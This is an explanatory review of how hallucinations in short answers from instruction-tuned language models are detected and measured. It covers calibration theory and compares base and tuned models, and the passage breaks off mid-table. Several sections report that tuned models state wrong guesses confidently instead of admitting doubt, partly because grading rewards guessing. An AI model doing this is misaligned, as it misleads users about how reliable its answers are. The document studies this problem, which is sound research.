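# Detecting hallucinations in short answers from instruction-tuned language models

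## Short answers, instruction tuning and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, and hallucination detection is the attempt to find such statements automatically. A short answer is a word, phrase or single sentence that makes one checkable claim. It gives a detector very little to examine, unlike a long answer, which has many sentences to compare with one another and with outside sources.

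Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) give an example of the difficulty in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. The model answered "hydrogen gas (H2)", but the correct answer is hydrogen chloride.

A checker with only the text has a fluent reply of the right kind, since the question asks for a gas and the reply names one. The reply contains no hedge and no second sentence that might contradict the first. Access to the model's internal figures makes the error harder to detect, because they all suggest that the answer is right. The model gave the start of its answer a probability of 0.98, and when the researchers sampled ten more answers, the semantic entropy (the spread of the answers over distinct meanings) was practically zero. The reply also gives no sign that the same model could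 answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues had picked questions that it answered correctly in six tries out of six, then added a preface in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project. With the preface, the model answered this question incorrectly.

### What counts as a hallucination

For short answers, the most suitable definition of a hallucination is a wrong or unsupported answer stated without any sign of doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for this definition in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, because hedging warns the reader that an answer may be wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also argue for it in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, but they found that only 35% of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% meant unfaithfulness to a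 supplied text, and 4% meant inconsistency within a response. Studies can therefore differ on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure or as good behavior.

"Doubt" here means doubt expressed in the answer's wording, which is usually all that someone reading a chat window can see. A model can state an answer flatly while its probabilities are split between that answer and another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate three signals of confidence: the probabilities the model assigns to its text, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behavior such as hedging or refusing. They warn that one signal can be accurate while another is not.

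Many short answers also depend on their context, in two ways that call for different checks.

An answer may have no meaning without its question. For example, "1912" is a claim only when it answers a question, such as when the Titanic sank. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, faced this problem when using software to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. "Paris" alone does not imply that the capital of France is Paris, but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" One of their remedies was to attach the question to each answer before passing the answers to an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another.

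An answer may also be right only relative to a passage or an earlier conversation. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I still return this?", and it replies "Yes", the reply gets its meaning from the question. Whether it is true depends on the returns policy in the chatbot's instructions and on the purchase date the customer mentioned two messages ago. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the common label "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the prompt, and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or the outside world.

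### Tokens, sampling and temperature

The 0.98 in the hydrochloric acid case is the probability of a token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

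An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Because this product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often normalize for length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens, which here gives about 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues remark that this works fairly well in practice but has little theoretical backing. In short answers, the useful information tends to come at the start. Simhi and colleagues used only the first token of the answer itself, skipping openers such as "The answer is", because later tokens often had high probability whether or not the answer was right.

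The software turns probabilities into text by picking a token at each step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws, so two runs with different seeds can produce different answers. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

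If a model gives a one-token answer probability 0.8 and its only rival 0.2 at temperature 1, the odds are 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and the more likely answer's probability rises to 0.94. The chance that fifteen draws all produce that answer rises from about 4% to about 40%. So whether a model appears to repeat itself depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose.

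### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Asking a model the same question again can distinguish one kind of error from another. The word "confabulation" has different meanings in two of the papers that use this method, although Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both.

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception.

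Kim and colleagues put each question to a model under many conditions: paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different decoding settings. If any condition produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. Because decoding settings are among the conditions, one correct sample is enough to rule out a confabulation. The sotorasib example, the 2024 paper's standard illustration of a confabulation, does not meet the 2026 definition.

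| Asked again, the wrong answer… | Does any tested condition bring out the right answer? | Example | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Confabulation for Kim and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes | yes | Sotorasib's target | yes | no |
| changes | no | a birthday the model never learned | yes | yes |
| stays the same | yes | "hydrogen gas" | no | no |
| stays the same | no | a misconception absorbed in training | no | yes |

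The birthday row comes from Kalai and colleagues, who asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in the autumn. With 365 dates to choose from and no information about the right one, the model is likely to answer wrongly however the question is worded, though three attempts do not prove that every rewording would fail.

These plainer names avoid the clash. An arbitrary error is a wrong answer that changes when someone asks the same question again, and a stable error is a wrong answer that stays the same. A question counts as an unrecovered error if the model answers it wrongly, without expressing doubt, under every tested rewording. Both arbitrary and stable errors can be unrecovered.

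Each label depends on how much the experimenter varied the sampling or the wording. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent only if the greedy answer is wrong and fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 all share its meaning. By the arithmetic above, the same test would find fewer such errors at temperature 1. Trying more rewordings can lower the count of unrecovered errors but never raise it, so Kim and colleagues treat their count as an upper bound on what the model cannot reach. They tried up to 30 paraphrases per question and found that the labels settled at about ten.

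Recovery is also a weak test of knowledge, since a question can count as recovered even if the model doesn't reliably know the answer. Among questions recovered under at least one condition, the median share of paraphrases with a correct answer was 17% for Gemma 3 12B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. It sorts hallucinations by certainty and knowledge, in a grid much like the table above, but counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly and consistently under direct prompts.

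### From base model to instruction-tuned model

The word "Instruct" in a model's name means that the model has been instruction-tuned. Developers often publish open models in pairs, such as Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Other model families label the tuned version "Chat" or "it".

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Given a question, the base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because some of its training text, such as exam papers, lists one question after another.

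Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on requests paired with good replies. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text it imitates is now a helpful answer. Preference training usually follows, in which a person or another model compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

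Pretraining pushes a model's token probabilities toward the frequencies of real text. Preference training then shifts them toward answers that win comparisons, and people may well prefer a crisp answer to a hesitant one. This matters for detection because a token probability of 0.98 may not carry the same information after preference training as it did before.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Separately, it ranks well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the values of the scores.

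The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The usual measure of how well a detector ranks answers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes it as a count over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Many detectors output suspicion instead of confidence. For these, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the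 higher score, which gives the same result.

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A model answers six questions, three of them correctly, and two detectors each assign a confidence score to every answer.

| Question | Model's answer | Right? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Author of *Emma* | Jane Austen | yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
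| Largest planet in the solar system | Jupiter | yes | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | no | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Year the Titanic sank | 1911 | no | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Longest river in France | Seine | no | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The six answers form nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Detector A scores the right answer higher in all nine, so its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated. With bins a tenth wide, all six answers fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where the average confidence is 0.96 and the accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE is 0.46. Detector B has an ECE of 0 because it gives every answer 50% and half of them are right. However, all nine pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot tell "Jupiter" from "Sydney". Yona and colleagues make the same point with a score that gives 0.6 to everything.

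If Detector A had given "Sydney" 0.975, that answer would have ranked above "Jupiter", and the AUROC would have dropped to 8/9, or 0.89, while the ECE would have barely changed. Narrowing the bins so that each holds one answer would raise Detector A's ECE from 0.46 to 0.48 without any change to the detector. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this dependence on bins among the weaknesses of ECE.

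They also describe the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Detector A scores 0.44 and Detector B scores 0.25, so here the Brier score favors Detector B, which cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about which measure should carry more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful one for deployment, because it does not measure whether the confidence figures are meaningful. Yona and colleagues recommend prioritizing the separation of right answers from wrong ones over calibration. The choice should depend on how the scores will be used. Calibration is needed when a person reads "95% sure" beside an answer, while a system that withholds its riskiest answers needs good ranking and a sensible cutoff. With Detector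 A, withholding every answer scored under 90% stops none of the three errors, but withholding the lowest-scoring half stops all three.

For short answers in particular, poor ranking seems harder to fix than poor calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Given some answers already marked right or wrong, an engineer can calibrate Detector A by rescaling its scores, but no such rescaling can improve Detector B's ranking.

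A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 is less useful than it may appear. Yona and colleagues reviewed results on realistic factual questions and found most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

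### The main question sets

Both measures require every answer to be labeled right or wrong, so detector studies rely on a few public sets of questions with reference answers.

- TriviaQA contains trivia questions, most with short answers.
- NQ-Open contains real questions that people typed into Google, chosen to be answerable without a source text.
- SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, with each answer in the passage. Farquhar and colleagues removed the passages, because with them the models made too few errors to study, so a "SQuAD" result may concern memory instead of reading.
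- SimpleQA contains short factual questions with a single verifiable answer, written to probe what a model knows.
- TruthfulQA contains questions that target common misconceptions.

TruthfulQA should be treated separately because models' wrong answers to its questions often repeat what many people have written. A model is likely to give such an answer consistently, so a detector that looks for changing answers is more likely to miss it. The same detector could therefore do well on TriviaQA and badly on TruthfulQA even if both experiments were sound. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces common misconceptions in particular, so a better TruthfulQA score after tuning is weak evidence that a model has improved on obscure facts such as birthdays.

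## Theory of why training makes answers confident, and its tests

When researchers sample many answers from a base model, the share that agree with one another is often close to the model's accuracy, even though pretraining does not directly teach the model how likely its answers are to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation of this match that also suggests why some forms of instruction tuning destroy it.

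### Grouping answers by meaning

Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence when an answer can take many wordings. A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and its probability is divided among them. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a function that sorts every possible reply to a question into groups by meaning. A group's probability is the sum over its replies:

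P(group) = Σ P(reply), over all replies in the group

The semantic confidence is the probability of the largest group of replies with the same meaning, and the model's answer is that group's meaning. If 70% of the probability falls on replies that mean Paris, 20% on Rome and 10% on Berlin, the answer is Paris and the semantic confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if the largest group is right for 70% of the questions with 70% semantic confidence, and likewise at every other level. Smaller groups don't have to meet this condition, so those with 20% probability, like Rome here, need not be right 20% of the time.

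### How calibration follows from the loss

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For each training text, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text, so a lower probability means a higher loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues consider a simple change to a model. The change multiplies the probability of every reply in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the model's semantic confidence, then rescales the probabilities of all replies so that they add up to 1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such change lowers its average loss on them.

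A model might be right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. Suppose the change lowers the probability of the largest group of replies from 0.7 to 0.6, which raises the total for all other replies from 0.3 to 0.4. Replies keep their relative probabilities within the group and outside it, so only these totals affect the loss.

- On the 60% of questions where the largest group is right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154.
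- On the other 40%, the loss falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288.
- The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288, or about −0.023.

The overconfident model therefore had an easy improvement available. The general case works the same way. With confidence c, accuracy a and a factor of e^w on the largest group, the average change in loss is

ln(1 + c(e^w − 1)) − a·w

At w = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. A small cut to the group therefore lowers the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small boost lowers it when accuracy exceeds confidence. When the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no cut or boost of any size lowers the loss.

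Halving the gap between confidence and accuracy cuts the possible gain to about a quarter. A model with 70% confidence and 65% accuracy could reduce its loss by only about 0.006, so removing the last few points of miscalibration would barely lower the loss.

### The proved and the conjectured steps

The theorem links calibration to the loss, but it doesn't show that real training produces calibrated models. Nakkiran and colleagues give a three-step argument that it does, with some steps better supported than others.

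| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can easily predict how its answers will divide among the groups before it writes anything, the reweighting is easy for it to learn. | A proof that a small addition to the model could carry out the reweighting, though not that training would find it |
| If the reweighting is easy to learn and lowers the loss, pretraining will already have made it. | An assumption, backed by a proof of a weaker result |
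| If no such reweighting lowers the loss, the model is calibrated. | A full proof, in both directions |

The need to predict the answer in advance comes from writing one token at a time. To make Paris answers less likely overall, a model must start adjusting at its first token. Moving the group from 0.7 to 0.6 takes a factor of about 0.64 on each Paris reply. In the proof, the model multiplies each candidate token's probability by

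1 + (0.64 − 1) × g

and then rescales, where g is the chance that a reply starting with that token will end up meaning Paris. For the token "Paris", g is 1, and its probability falls by a seventh. For "Rome", g is 0, and its probability rises by a third. For "The", which might begin a sentence about either city, g could still be 0.7. Its probability then stays the same, and the correction has to wait for a later token.

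A model can plausibly estimate g for a question about a capital city, but is much less likely to for a math problem that takes ten lines of working, because the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. The theory therefore predicts calibration for direct answers but makes no such prediction for step-by-step reasoning.

The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the model's training text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions.

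### Why reward-based training has no such guarantee

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that a model minimizes it on average by giving each outcome its true probability. Supervised fine-tuning also uses cross-entropy, but on example replies instead of general text, so the argument also applies to fine-tuning for questions like those in the fine-tuning data.

RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program marks each answer right or wrong, have different objectives. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes answer A right 60% of the time and answer B right 40% of the time. The model gives A with probability q and earns 1 point whenever it is right. Its average reward is

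0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6. Training purely on this reward pushes the model to give A every time, with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. DPO has no such score for right answers, but its objective concerns which of two replies people prefer, so it gives no direct reason for confidence to match accuracy either.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward-based training, but it doesn't rule it out.

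### Tests on base and tuned models

To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The evaluations used two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

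Each prompt contained five examples in the desired style: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for math only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Another model, Qwen3-14B, reduced full-sentence answers to their core and grouped answers to factual questions by meaning. Semantic confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, so 35 out of 50 gave 70%. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which depends less on where the bin boundaries are set.

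| | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step by step (math only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | nearly all well calibrated | nearly all well calibrated | underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models | many miscalibrated, usually overconfident | many miscalibrated, usually overconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Calibration in base models did not depend much on size. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated for short answers, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model can often be wrong and still be calibrated if its answers vary enough to reflect how often it is wrong.

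On GSM8K, step-by-step answers were underconfident because the most common final answer was almost always right but often made up a modest share of the 50 samples. Short final answers that follow a long chain of reasoning therefore need separate calibration tests, even if the same model is well calibrated when it answers directly. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) treats calibration in multi-step reasoning as an open question and tests it on long scientific answers.

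Tuned models differ from their base models in training data and chat format as well as training objective, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the objective's effect. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer by comparing three related models: Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version with supervised fine-tuning (zephyr-7b-sft-full), and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO (zephyr-7b-dpo-full). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. The theory predicts this pattern, which suggests that the miscalibration comes from the preference stage rather than from instruction tuning as a whole. However, the evidence is limited to one family of 7-billion-parameter models and one DPO recipe.

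To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers also trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. They did this for all three answer styles, giving 15 cases. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. The poor predictions were for step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle it could be used to detect miscalibration on questions without an answer key. The evidence for that use is thin, with only 15 cases, all from one model family and one set of problems.

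These results hold for sampling at temperature 1. A lower temperature concentrates the samples on the most likely answer without making that answer correct more often, so it can make a calibrated model look overconfident.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

A calibrated model still makes mistakes. Kalai and Vempala (2024; first released in 2023) gave a statistical reason for some of them in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People write sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well must give them some probability. But no rule separates the true ones from the false ones, and most of the ones a model could make up are false.

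Kalai and Vempala studied an idealized case in which the training text contains no errors and each document states at most one such fact. They proved that, with high probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

If many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably never appear in it. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not predict errors about national capitals, which appear many times.

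Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover questions and "I don't know" replies. They compared writing a valid answer with an easier task, which is to sort a half-and-half mixture of valid answers and random errors. Any language model can do this sorting: call an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

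For a birthday that never appears in training, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so the first term is close to 1. The second is about 2/364, because there are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is the difference between the model and its training text in the total probability of answers above the cutoff. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration for much the same reason.

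In these proofs, "calibration" means how closely the model's output matches the statistics of its training text, whereas semantic calibration compares confidence with accuracy. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but its output would match ordinary text very poorly. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since training after the base stage can reduce errors while making the model less calibrated in this sense.

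The bound also does not explain some well-known hallucinations. Models often invent book and article references, even though most real references appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models may store such facts poorly.

The errors that the bound does explain are relatively easy to detect. A semantically calibrated base model with no information about a birthday should spread its samples over many dates, so asking again would show that the answer was a guess.

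### Why guessing pays under common grading

Tuned chatbots state guesses instead of admitting that they don't know, which pretraining doesn't explain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average score whenever p is above zero, even when the model is guessing someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

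A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and stating the rule in the question. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. At 70% it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, and "I don't know" is better. (The 2025 preprint lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

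Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below an answer containing hallucinations.

The calculation shows the best strategy for a test-taker, but not that benchmarks made any particular model guess. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports more direct evidence from reinforcement learning in which "I don't know" earned its own reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Incentives can therefore change how often a model guesses, at least when they are part of its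 training.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They tested each model with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. They ran these tests first on plain questions and then on questions with a stated reward of half a point for abstaining. That reward creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for errors, and the researchers reported the results as penalty scores, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

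| Model | Accuracy, plain questions | Accuracy with the check | Penalty score, reward stated | Same score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. Under penalty scoring, it improved every result, including those on plain questions, where Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the reward also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

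The models still answered too often. They abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) addresses the difference between abstaining more often and abstaining at the stated threshold in open models. *I-CALM* (2026) extends the idea from benchmarks to practical use by putting the payoffs in the prompt of a deployed model.

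Kalai and colleagues concede that few real users state a confidence threshold. They also score each answer only as right, wrong or an abstention, which leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

### Calibration and individual answers

Calibration limits how often a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. If a model is perfectly calibrated, an answer that appears in nearly every sample is right nearly every time. An overconfident model's samples can agree on a wrong answer much more often, so a detector that relies on disagreement between samples can miss more of its errors.

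Calibration describes averages over a set of questions, so it can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. If a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% semantic confidence in each answer, about 30 of the answers will be wrong, and they will have the same confidence score as the correct ones.

A calibrated score is more useful for detecting errors if it varies between questions. A second calibrated model, with 95% confidence on half the questions and 45% on the rest, is also right 70% of the time, but its AUROC is about 0.80. Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem applies equally to both models. Even in the second model, one in twenty of the high-confidence answers is wrong, and the score cannot distinguish these errors from the correct answers in that group.

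A loss of calibration doesn't always make hallucinations harder to detect, since a model can become overconfident while the ranking of its answers by confidence stays the same. The theory doesn't predict whether tuning preserves that ranking in practice.

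## Comparing confidence before and after instruction tuning

Experiments that compare base models with their tuned versions show how much instruction tuning worsens calibration. Fewer of them show whether tuned models still tend to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The results also depend on how researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer.

### Three ways to measure confidence in one answer

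Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Researchers can estimate its confidence from the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens, from its response when asked whether the answer is true or false, or from its stated confidence, given as a percentage or phrase.

| Method | Prompt | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: | the probability of "Sydney" as the next text |
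| P(True) | Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is this answer (A) true or (B) false? | the probability of "(A)" |
| Stated percentage | What is the capital of Australia? Give your best guess and the chance, from 0% to 100%, that it is right. | the number in the reply |
| Stated phrase | What is the capital of Australia? Give your best guess and rate your confidence from "very low" to "very high". | a number that the researcher assigns to the phrase, such as 0.83 for "high" |

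P(True) avoids dividing probability among many wordings, since the model only chooses between two labels. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested it on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, typical scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, not AUROC. On short-answer tasks, the models also did better when the prompt listed five of their sampled answers before asking about one of them.

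In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use a variant in which they ask the model whether the answer is correct, then divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has a probability of 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

Stated confidence needs only the text of the reply, so it also works with commercial models that hide their probabilities.

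### Six model pairs on multiple-choice questions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the markers that show which text is the user's and which is the model's, they tested each tuned model with and without the template. They read the probabilities of the answer letters A to D.

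| ECE on MMLU | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Tuning made the models more accurate but less calibrated. On average, it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13, and the template added another 1.1 points to accuracy and nearly 3 to ECE. (The paper writes the ECE increases with a percent sign, but they are points.) Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose by 32 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by only 2. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average ECE increase from tuning would be about 9 points.

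The calculation uses the model's confidence in all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones, so these values are not directly comparable with an ECE calculated only from the model's chosen answers.

### The same answer in the model's turn and the user's turn

The researchers then asked the models for their confidence in each of the four options, using P(True), percentages and phrases. In the usual chat layout, the option appeared in the model's turn, as if the model had given it as an answer. In the alternative layout, the user's message contained both the question and the option.

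| Average ECE on MMLU | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, no template | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tuned, answer in the model's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in their own turn than in the user's, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, showed gaps of 8 to 22 points. Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration with all three methods. With phrases, the tuned models were then better calibrated than the base models.

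The chat template makes this effect possible by marking which text is the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a plain language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from someone else's. However, the prompts for percentages and phrases also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so wording may explain part of the gap.

The improvement in ECE is weak evidence of better error detection. Only one of the four options is ever right, so confidence should average 25%. In the model's turn, it averaged from about 50% to 79%, depending on the method. Lowering every confidence score would bring the average closer to 25%, even if right and wrong options remained just as hard to tell apart. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have shown whether moving the answer also improves the ranking of right options over wrong ones.

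### Evidence from free short answers

An MMLU prompt includes the right answer among its options, and the model only has to pick a letter. Chatbot users type questions without listing possible answers, so claims about free short answers need to be tested separately.

The same study provides some evidence on the effect of turns. Confidence was higher in the model's turn, by 8 to 20 points on MMLU questions without the options and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA. The study's comparison of base and tuned models did not include these questions.

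*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence before and after instruction tuning in five model pairs, using 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects. They used greedy decoding and measured confidence as the length-normalized probability of each answer. The last column below is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

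| Model | ECE, base → tuned | Wrong answers with confidence of 0.95 or more | Share of answers at that confidence that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.10 → 0.38 | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 → 0.40 | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% |
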